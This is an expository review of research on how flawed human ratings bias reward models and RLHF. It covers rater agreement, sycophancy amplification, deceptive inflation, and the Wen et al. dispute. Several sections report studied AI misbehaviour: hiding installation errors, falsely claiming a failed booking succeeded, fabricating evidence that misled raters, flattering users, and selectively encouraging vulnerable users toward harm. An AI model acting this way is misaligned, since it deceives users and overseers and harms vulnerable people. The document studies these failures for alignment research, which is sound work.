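An overall preference can hide errors that a checklist might help raters catch. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a contract or drafting questions for a client. Legal experts wrote a checklist, or rubric, for each task that awarded points for particular content and deducted them for faults, including hallucinations. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels of quality by telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness and three other respects.

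Lawyers comparing two documents chose the higher-quality one 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents with a rubric instead, the higher-quality one got the better score only 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half. Each comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring a document with the rubric took 4.7 minutes. Most rubric items did little to distinguish between levels of quality, and about three quarters of item-by-item comparisons were ties. These results favour direct comparison, which most preference datasets use.

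However, the higher-quality document was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote the lower-quality documents to be longer than the excellent ones, and had some of the same lawyers repeat 300 comparisons. The lawyers chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

To estimate how much of the original preference came from length, the researchers assumed that reversing the lengths changed nothing else. If $L$ is the advantage of being longer and $Q$ is the advantage from everything else, then

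$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives an $L$ of 13.3 percentage points and a $Q$ of 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage of 20.3 points over chance. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%. It also assumes that the longer rewrites were no better in substance than the documents they replaced. If they contained more useful analysis, the lawyers had a good reason to change their minds.

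By the same calculation, lawyers would choose the excellent document 57.0% of the time if both documents were the same length, only about three points more than the rubrics achieved. The researchers did not test the rubrics on documents with reversed lengths, so it is unclear whether comparisons would keep their advantage when length gives no clue to quality.

Yang and colleagues also varied general quality rather than correctness, and didn't insert known legal errors. A document written to be excellent can still misstate the law, so the experiment is better evidence about whether lawyers can recognise thorough work than about whether they notice false statements.

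### Why agreement is not accuracy

Besides overlooking the same error, raters can agree because they rely on the same misleading feature, a possibility Yang and colleagues also raise. Jha's data contain a likely example. In 9.2% of comparisons, both crowdworkers chose one answer and both experts chose the other, so if one answer was better, two people agreed on the worse one.

Suppose that raters know nothing about a subject and that each chooses the longer of two answers 84% of the time, whichever is correct. The chance that two of them agree is

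$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

This is about the rate at which Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another. It stays the same however often the longer answer is correct, but the raters' accuracy does not:

| Pairs in which the longer answer is correct | Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 77% | 87% |
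| 50% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 73% | 36% | 31% |

In the last row, a majority of five does worse than a single rater, as larger groups would with the most convincing Wikipedia hoaxes.

People can score high on agreement, even after correction for chance, without being good at finding errors. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowdworkers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected scale, and the researchers call this good. But AC1 gives high values when one verdict is rare. Two people who each marked a random 16% of answers as false, without reading them, would score about 0.63. In the second experiment, crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%.

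Disagreement between two raters is more informative when one answer is correct and the other is wrong, because one of the raters must be mistaken. If they agree 73% of the time, their average accuracy can't be above 86.5%, but it could be as low as 13.5%.

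## What does a reward model learn from mistaken ratings?

A reward model learns to predict raters' choices, including their mistakes. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many comparisons. But if raters usually miss the same kind of error, the reward model learns to score answers with that error too highly, and training a language model on those scores then makes such answers more common.

### Mistakes made at random

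Suppose that raters press the wrong button in a fraction $e$ of comparisons, whatever the two answers contain. If they would choose answer A with probability $p$ without these slips, they actually choose it with probability

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

With $p$ at 0.9 and $e$ at 0.2, this comes to 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds of the choice, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the mistakes shrink this difference from 2.20 to 1.05. The reward model underestimates how much better A is, but still gives it the higher score, as it does for any $e$ below one half. At one half, the choices contain no information about which answer is better.

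Random mistakes still cause problems. In this example, a developer needs roughly six times as many comparisons to be equally confident about which answer raters prefer. The reward model also distinguishes less well between bad answers and terrible ones. With 20% of choices reversed, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, so an answer that every rater would reject scores only 1.39 below its competitor, not much further below than one that 90% would reject.

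Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs from four public preference datasets. They report that reward models performed about as well as before until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. The models' probabilities moved towards 0.5 instead of reversing, as the calculation predicts.

The detailed results are less reassuring. With 30% of labels swapped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a reward model that kept 79% of a best accuracy of 70% would score 55% and lose most of its advantage over guessing.

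A developer who knows the error rate can reverse the calculation: $(0.74 - 0.2)/(1 - 0.4) = 0.9$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of this correction for direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The same work gives a range of 5% to 20% for most real error rates.

Real raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that they disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. The simulated raters in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. These mistakes do less harm because the worse answer is almost as good as the better one. But the simulated raters never choose the worse answer more than half the time, so the simulation leaves out the case where a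 false answer is more convincing than a true one.

### Mistakes in the same direction

Now suppose that raters compare a correct but hedged answer with a wrong but assertive one. They notice the error with probability $d$ and then always choose the correct answer. Otherwise they choose the assertive answer with probability $a$, which is above one half if they treat confidence as a sign of quality, as people often do. The correct answer wins with probability

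$$d + (1-d)(1-a)$$

The table assumes $a = 0.7$ for illustration and is not estimated from data. The third column is the difference in reward that a reward model would learn from many such choices.

| Errors that raters notice | Correct answer wins | Reward of correct answer minus wrong one | Majority of five raters chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | −0.53 | 27% |
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 | 39% |
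| 25% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 45% |
| 48% | 64% | +0.56 | 74% |
| 89% | 92% | +2.48 | over 99% |

The correct answer loses on average when raters notice fewer than about 29% of the errors. For other values of $a$ above one half, the threshold is $1 - \frac{1}{2a}$. Even raters who choose the assertive answer whenever they miss an error ($a = 1$) would therefore favour correct answers if they noticed more than half the errors.

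The last three detection rates come from experiments described earlier: 25% for small inventions and 48% for large ones in Nahar and colleagues' chatbot answers, and 89% for GPT-3's false tweets. Those participants judged one text at a time, and might have noticed more errors if they had seen a correct answer alongside. The formula also assumes that raters never wrongly suspect the correct answer, and that they always vote against an answer when they notice an error in it.

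When raters notice only 20% of the errors, more ratings only make the reward model's estimate of the −0.24 difference more precise. A majority vote does worse than a single rater, as with the most convincing hoaxes. Correcting for random mistakes also makes the estimate worse. If the correct answer won 44% of the time and a developer assumed that 20% of choices were slips, they would calculate that raters truly prefer the correct answer $(0.44 - 0.2)/0.6$, or 40%, of the time.

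Cleaning the data can have the same problem. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences significantly harmed the reward model, and that reversing the labels that looked incorrect improved its performance on a validation set. This works if most labels are right. In the illustration, though, most of the choices are wrong, so reversing the labels that disagree with the rest would reverse the correct ones.

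### How training magnifies a small bias

A reward difference of 0.24 is small, and corresponds to raters choosing the wrong answer 56% of the time. Training can turn it into a much larger difference in how often the assistant gives each answer. If training fully maximises the reward minus the penalty described in the first section, then for any two answers to the same prompt

$$\frac{\pi(\text{wrong})}{\pi(\text{correct})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{wrong})}{\pi_0(\text{correct})} \times e^{(r_{\text{wrong}} - r_{\text{correct}})/\beta}$$

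With $\beta$ at 0.1, a difference of 0.24 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 11. If the assistant gave these two answers equally often before training, it now gives the wrong one 92% of the time. Real training usually stops before this optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. The formula also magnifies correct preferences, which is why random mistakes do comparatively little harm.

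Training adds fewer wrong answers when the starting model rarely gives them. If the model gave the wrong answer only 0.1% of the time, the same factor would raise this to about 1.1%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, for prompts in which a user states a false belief, training increases agreement with the belief exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for answers that agree than for answers that correct it. Here $r$ is an answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. If the penalty is strong enough that training changes the model only slightly, agreement increases in nearly the same cases as those where agreeing answers have the higher average reward. A few answers with very high rewards can determine whether agreement increases when the penalty is weak.

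Suppose that every correction has a reward of 1. Of the answers that agree with the user, 95% have a reward of 0 and 5% are so persuasive that they have a reward of 3. Corrections score much higher on average. If the assistant starts out agreeing half the time, training with $\beta$ at 1 lowers this to 42%, but training with $\beta$ at 0.5 raises it to 74%. Stronger optimisation can therefore lead to more falsehoods even when the reward model usually favours the truth, if some false answers are convincing enough.

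The strength of raters' preferences matters, as well as which answer wins more often. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but loses to the tenth 99% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so corrections receive the higher average reward. An occasional correction that nearly every rater recognises as better can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

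Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which a simulated user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

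They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Most prompts were of the second kind, so optimising against these reward models made many answers more truthful.

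Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who holds the misconception in a prompt may prefer an answer that confirms it. They didn't test this, but it fits the finding that Chatbot Arena users, who rate answers to their own prompts, have an unusually strong preference for answers that agree with invalid moral and interpersonal claims.

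### Raters who see only part of what happened

The illustration above assumes that raters habitually choose the assertive answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that similar problems can arise even when raters weigh the evidence sensibly, if they can't see everything the assistant did.

In one example, an assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. If the second installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the assistant has added a command that hides error messages. A log that doesn't mention the second program could mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried to install the program. A rater who thinks a hidden failure is unlikely prefers this log to one that shows an error, so training rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

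In another example, a successful installation prints no message by default, and the rater suspects that the assistant skipped it. The assistant can dispel this suspicion by printing a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read, so training rewards the unnecessary log. Advising raters to be more sceptical would help only the rater in the first example, because this one is already too suspicious.

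Lang and colleagues assume that the rater forms a belief about what happened from what they can see, then chooses between options according to their expected value under that belief. If $J$ is the average true value of what an assistant does and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is its average value as the rater perceives it, training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. The two differ by

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

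where $E^+$ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the result and $E^-$ is the average amount by which they underestimate it. Cases of overestimation count as zero in $E^-$, and cases of underestimation count as zero in $E^+$.

The paper defines two failures by comparing the trained assistant with the best possible one. In deceptive inflation, the trained assistant looks better than the best possible one, and the rater overestimates it more. This definition doesn't require intent to deceive. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the trained assistant less, but its true performance is worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

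The example of the invented rater in the first section is a simple case of deceptive inflation. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. When the wrong answers became more convincing, $J$ stayed at 0.80 but $J_{\text{obs}}$ rose from 0.80 to 0.85. The share of all answers that were wrong but accepted ($E^+$) rose from 0.08 to 0.13, while the share that were right but rejected ($E^-$) stayed at 0.08.

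Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur if training produces an assistant that isn't truly the best and the best one doesn't look best to the rater. The trained assistant has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best one, so by the equation its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons from a single rater with fixed values, whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It also assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Lang and colleagues consider this model of the rater optimistic and expect real mistakes to cause problems at least as bad. The theory fits an assistant that works out of sight better than it fits a written answer, since a rater can read every word of the answer. But the rater can't tell from the words alone whether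 they are true, which creates a similar gap between how good an answer looks and how good it is.

### Can a developer allow for what raters believe?

If a developer knows what raters believe when they see a given log, the raters' choices can sometimes reveal the true reward. Suppose a silent log makes a rater think success and failure are equally likely, and the rater's choices imply that such a log is worth 3 points. Success could be worth 6 points and failure 0, or both could be worth 3. If another kind of log makes the rater 90% sure of success, and the rater's choices imply that it is worth 5.4 points, then success must be worth 6 points and failure 0 to fit both logs.

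Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If no two different sets of values would produce the same choices, the choices determine the true value of every course of events, up to a constant. Small errors in the developer's assumptions about raters' beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred values. When the condition fails, some values that fit the choices perfectly can lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

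A developer could use a similar method in the illustration with assertive answers if they knew that raters notice 20% of errors and otherwise choose the assertive answer 70% of the time. The hedged answer would win 44% of comparisons if it were correct and the assertive one wrong, but only 24% if the reverse were true. The developer could therefore identify the hedged answer as correct even though it lost most of its comparisons. But if raters never noticed errors, the hedged answer would win 30% of the time in both cases, and no analysis of their choices could show which answer was correct.

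This would be hard to do with real raters. Telling 44% from 24% reliably takes dozens of ratings for each pair. A developer would also need to know how often raters notice each kind of error, and that rate varies greatly between experiments.

Lang and colleagues tested their method, which allows for raters' beliefs, on four versions of the installation examples, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew. It produced the best behaviour in three of the four versions, while ordinary RLHF never did. In one of those three, according to the theory, the raters' choices left the true values uncertain, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. They also point out that people don't form a complete belief about everything that might have happened in a complex system, so a practical version of the method would have to model people's beliefs about a few important features.

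### Measured biases in reward models

Researchers can test a reward model by changing one feature of an answer and comparing the scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from a benchmark for reward models, along with instructions explaining the scale. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this number, the models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, for both the better and the worse answers.

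Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally don't contain numerical confidence scores, so raters probably didn't directly teach the reward models to favour a confidence score of 9 over a 2. The reward models may have generalised from assertive wording in the answers that raters preferred, or the association may already have existed in the language models that developers built them from.

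Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them newer and near the top of a public leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. When only the correct answer contained this phrase, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged, although a hedge on a wrong answer is useful to the reader.

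To measure the effect of agreement, Fein and colleagues used only questions that each reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user. An ideal reward model would always favour the right suggestion and never the wrong one.

| Reward model | Agreed with wrong suggestion | Agreed with right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
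| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |

The newer reward models distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones much better than the oldest does, but even the best of them switches away from a correct answer about a quarter of the time because a user suggested something else.

Length has the opposite effect in some newer models. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems. Each pair had a wrong solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one that was either of similar length or much longer, at about 477 words. The older DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct solution when it was much longer. Several newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was long. Their developers had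 selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

These tests show that reward models have biases similar to those of human raters, but not where the biases came from, because the researchers didn't trace them to particular ratings. Fein and colleagues also mostly used questions with known answers, so the biases may be larger or smaller on the open-ended requests where developers depend most on raters.

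### Correcting a biased reward

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections for the bias towards confidence. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further so that it favours high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It scores each answer without its confidence statement, then rewards high confidence if that score is above the recent average and penalises it if the score is below.

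Neither method needs gold labels, so both are cheap, but both use raters' approval as a substitute for correctness. If raters preferred a convincing false answer, PPO-M trains the reward model to score that answer higher when it is stated with high confidence.

The table shows some results for Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning. The first figure in each cell is the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The second is the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%.

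| Test | Ordinary RLHF | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.5 points, 54% | 39.9 points, 58% | 34.9 points, 49% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 17.3 points, 58% | 12.1 points, 56% | 4.6 points, 58% |
| SciQ (science) | 6.8 points, 65% | 2.7 points, 61% | 3.2 points, 59% |

Both corrections brought average confidence closer to average accuracy, usually with little change in accuracy. But in several cases the stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. A model can reduce its calibration error by stating lower confidence in every answer, which doesn't help a reader decide which answers to doubt.

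Fein and colleagues instead changed the reward model's internal calculations. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, before computing its score. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, $p$ (scaled to length 1), that represents hedging. They then removed this direction from every answer:

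$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The correction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. Afterwards, they tended to score direct wording higher on questions they got right and hedged wording higher on questions they got wrong. The reward models evidently had some information about which answers were right, but the penalty for hedging had hidden it. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

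The same method reduced the bias for or against length, but Fein and colleagues couldn't use it to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This is understandable, since agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer, and a reward model can't tell the two cases apart unless it knows whether the user's claim is true.

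Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from answers that endorse a user's false belief, just large enough to keep training from making such answers more common. In the example with a few very persuasive answers and $\beta$ at 0.5, the penalty would be about 0.53 points. They prove that this penalty changes the result of training as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The method also requires a reliable way to detect when a user's belief is false and an answer endorses it.

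Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against one of the newer reward models above and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and became less accurate on trivia questions that it had to answer in its own words. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The model may have expressed more confidence because dropping hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer.

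Without the length penalty, training didn't change the model's confidence or accuracy. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model gave lower scores to hedged answers, so a bias in a reward model doesn't always produce a visible change in the model it trains.

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. Training changes the answers the assistant writes, and the new bias may appear only in the new answers. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded. They propose optimising against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence,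 agreement and correctness of the resulting answers.

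## Has training on human approval made models more convincing than correct?

To find out whether RLHF misleads people, researchers have to show them a model's answers from before and after training and compare their verdicts with gold labels. Wen and colleagues did this with the reading questions and programming problems described in the first section. People approved more of the answers given after training, although about as many were wrong as before. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since found serious faults in the training of the model that answered the reading questions (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). When they corrected these faults, its answers became much more accurate. Training on the approval of ordinary users has a worse record, though much of the evidence for this comes from simulations.

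### Judging answers before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues used two open models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. For each reading question, the model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. The researchers trained this model separately against two reward models. One reward model was trained on people's evaluations, made without a time limit, of arguments about this kind of question, and the other on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward came from the rule that imitated raters by running the two easiest tests.

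The raters were probably more careful than most. The researchers hired 45 native English speakers for the reading questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept 35 after a trial round, dropping people who made too many mistakes, especially those who simply agreed with the model. They kept only 10 of 20 programmers. A correct verdict on a reading question paid \$3 and a wrong one \$1.50. Raters used a five-step scale from 0% to 100% to state how confident they were that an answer was right, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

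| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The starting figures for reading differ, even though the starting model was the same, because the questions were chosen partly based on whether the model answered them correctly before and after training.

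The raters were poor judges even before RLHF. Each reading question had two possible answers, so guessing would have made half of the verdicts wrong. The raters got 41% to 43% wrong, and after training against the task-specific reward model they did worse than guessing. For programs, rejecting every solution unread is a better baseline than guessing, because most of the solutions failed. Chandna and colleagues measured the initial model's accuracy at about 35%, so a rater who did this would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The raters did slightly better than that before RLHF and considerably worse afterwards.

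The table also shows what kind of mistake became more common. A wrong answer that a rater accepts adds to both the approval rate and the error rate, while a right answer that a rater rejects adds to errors but lowers approval. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the changes in the shares of wrong answers accepted ($E^+$) and right answers rejected ($E^-$) were

$$\Delta E^+ = \frac{\Delta\text{errors} + \Delta\text{approval}}{2}, \qquad \Delta E^- = \frac{\Delta\text{errors} - \Delta\text{approval}}{2}$$

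For programs, this gives a rise of about 14 points in wrong answers accepted and almost no change in right answers rejected. For the task-specific reading model, wrong answers accepted rose by 10.8 points and right answers rejected by 4.8, so about a third of the additional mistakes were rejections of right answers. "More convincing" doesn't fully describe this change, because training made the model's right answers harder to recognize as well as its wrong ones.

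Error rates rose for most raters (71% and 76% of readers with the two reward models, and nine of the ten programmers), so a few gullible people can't explain the results. Raters also tried at least as hard after RLHF. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. After RLHF, readers also more often said they were completely certain that a wrong answer was right.

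### How the wrong answers misled people

One reading question concerned open-access journals, which charge their readers nothing. The model wrongly answered that redirecting funds to them would bring publishers more money. Before RLHF, it argued that publishers could spend the money they would have made from subscriptions, which is the money they would lose. After RLHF, it defended the same wrong answer with what looked like quotations from economic research, including a claimed gain of \$1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. The rater accepted it, writing that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Even if the figures were real, they would concern national economies and not publishers' income, so a careful reader could have rejected the argument without checking them.

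The model invented evidence before RLHF too, but raters often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. Some of its early arguments also contradicted themselves. One gave reasons for answer A and then supported answer B, and the rater noticed. After RLHF, the arguments usually supported only one answer. The remaining errors in these examples, such as false quotations and quotations taken out of context, were harder to see because a rater has to search the story to find them.

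Something similar happened with the programs. Raters often began by looking for code that would crash in unusual cases, such as code that looks up an item before the start of a list. The trained model made fewer such mistakes. Its wrong programs also had fewer separate functions and a more tangled structure, which made them harder to follow. In one pair of wrong programs, the pre-RLHF program passed 58.1% of the official tests, but its clear layout let the rater see that it had missed a condition. The post-RLHF program passed only 32.6%, but the rater couldn't follow its logic and instead wrote three tests, all of which it passed.

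Wen and colleagues also trained both models directly on correctness, using the official answers and the full set of tests, and had raters judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards. On the reading questions, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they weren't sure. This suggests that the original rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the harm.

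Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector on their programming model, but it did little better than guessing. The detector was an improved version of a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had built the original probe to catch a model deliberately trained to write vulnerable code when a certain trigger appeared, and it worked almost perfectly. A model can write a wrong program without any internal sign like the one that deliberate training left.

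### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna and colleagues set out to build on this experiment and first repeated the training for the reading questions. As in the original, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, which was A in some runs and B in others. The original researchers' model answered B to 88.5% of the questions even before RLHF.

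The code revealed two likely causes. Both reward models received the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, though the stories averaged about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% of them did not contain enough information to settle the question.

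This left the model little to gain from becoming more accurate. It started out right about 52% of the time, and if it answered the other 12% to 14% of questions correctly and guessed the rest, it would be right about 56% or 57% of the time. It could still raise its reward by arguing more persuasively for a guess.

In a corrected version, Chandna and colleagues gave both the reward model and the model being trained the full story. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also changed the prompts and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Their reward model had learned from general human preferences, like the Chatbot Arena reward model. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%.

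They then kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain must have come from the full stories. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the reward model again didn't have the story. Either the newer model or the new prompts had removed the slight decline from the original experiment.

Wen and colleagues responded that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because real raters have limited time and information and the experiment was meant to imitate them. They hadn't prompted the model to deceive anyone or trained it on deceptive examples. The reward model's weaknesses also differed from those of the people who later judged the answers, so misleading those people took arguments that worked on judges the model had never been trained against.

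This defence of the reward model is reasonable up to a point, because many raters do judge factual answers without a source. But the raters in this experiment could search the story for three minutes, so a reward model that never sees it is a weaker judge than the people it stands in for. The defence also doesn't justify giving shortened stories to the model being trained. Shortening the stories doesn't imitate any weakness in raters and only keeps the model from finding the right answer.

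Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper doesn't mention these choices, although it describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the list of inputs for the model being trained, even though that model received part of it, so few readers would have noticed anything unusual.

### What remains of the experiment

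People accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models, and nobody in this dispute has challenged that measurement. The critique concerns how the models came to write misleading answers, and it casts doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models. For reading questions, the original experiment is now weak evidence for that claim.

Chandna and colleagues did not have people judge the new answers in the corrected experiment, so the remaining wrong answers may have become more convincing even as their number fell. At 49% accuracy, 51 of 100 answers are wrong, and at 72%, 28 are. If people accepted these wrong answers at the rates in Wen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena experiment (46.7% before training and 70.2% after), they would accept about 24 before training and 20 after. The total would fall slightly, but each remaining error would be much harder to spot.

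Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for only one of the three cases, leaving out the task-specific reward model, which also lacked the story, and the programs. They found that the programming model's input limit was too short for about a third of the problem descriptions, and that it could write no more than 384 tokens. Both limits might encourage dense, hard-to-read code, but they don't obviously explain why the wrong programs passed the raters' own tests. A reward based on two easy tests, much like the ones the raters wrote, explains that directly.

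The programming result is therefore more reliable, but its reward used no human ratings. It shows what happens when training rewards programs for passing the kind of check that hurried people make. A reward model trained on many real human judgments might behave differently, particularly if some raters tested the programs more thoroughly.

### An update that users liked

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is evidence from a product that 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

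OpenAI used user ratings as an additional reward in training, then relied on user feedback again when deciding whether to release the model. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval is a poor check on a model trained for approval, because answers that please people for the wrong reasons do well in both training and testing.

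OpenAI says only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the change. In its first statement, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, especially since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The episode shows that users can approve of a model that its own developer considers worse. Neither account includes figures for factual accuracy, so we can't tell how many more false claims users accepted.

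Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few answers themselves can make the same mistakes as raters. Asking the raters again may not help much either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for choice blindness by having people compare unfamiliar texts, then secretly swapping the one they chose for the one they rejected. People failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. Between one-sixth and one-third of the labels had to be corrupted before the reward signal fell by half, yet the models' standard accuracy score hardly changed, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the loss.

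### Training on simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once, but an experiment can change the feedback alone. In 2024, before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users. (Carroll is also one of the three critics of Wen and colleagues' experiment.)

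In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This resembles Lang and colleagues' example of hidden installation errors, but here an actual language model was trained.

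In another setting, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, asked a chatbot therapist about it. Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who would reward encouragement. When only 2% would, the trained model encouraged those vulnerable users and still gave suitable advice to the rest. It distinguished the two groups by background details about their character, and the result held when those details didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

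This happens because a model earns the most approval by treating the two groups differently. Encouraging everyone would please only two users in 100, and giving everyone sound advice would please the other 98, but a model that can tell the groups apart can please all 100. That raises average approval by only two points over giving everyone sound advice, so a developer watching the average would see a small improvement and no sign of harm.

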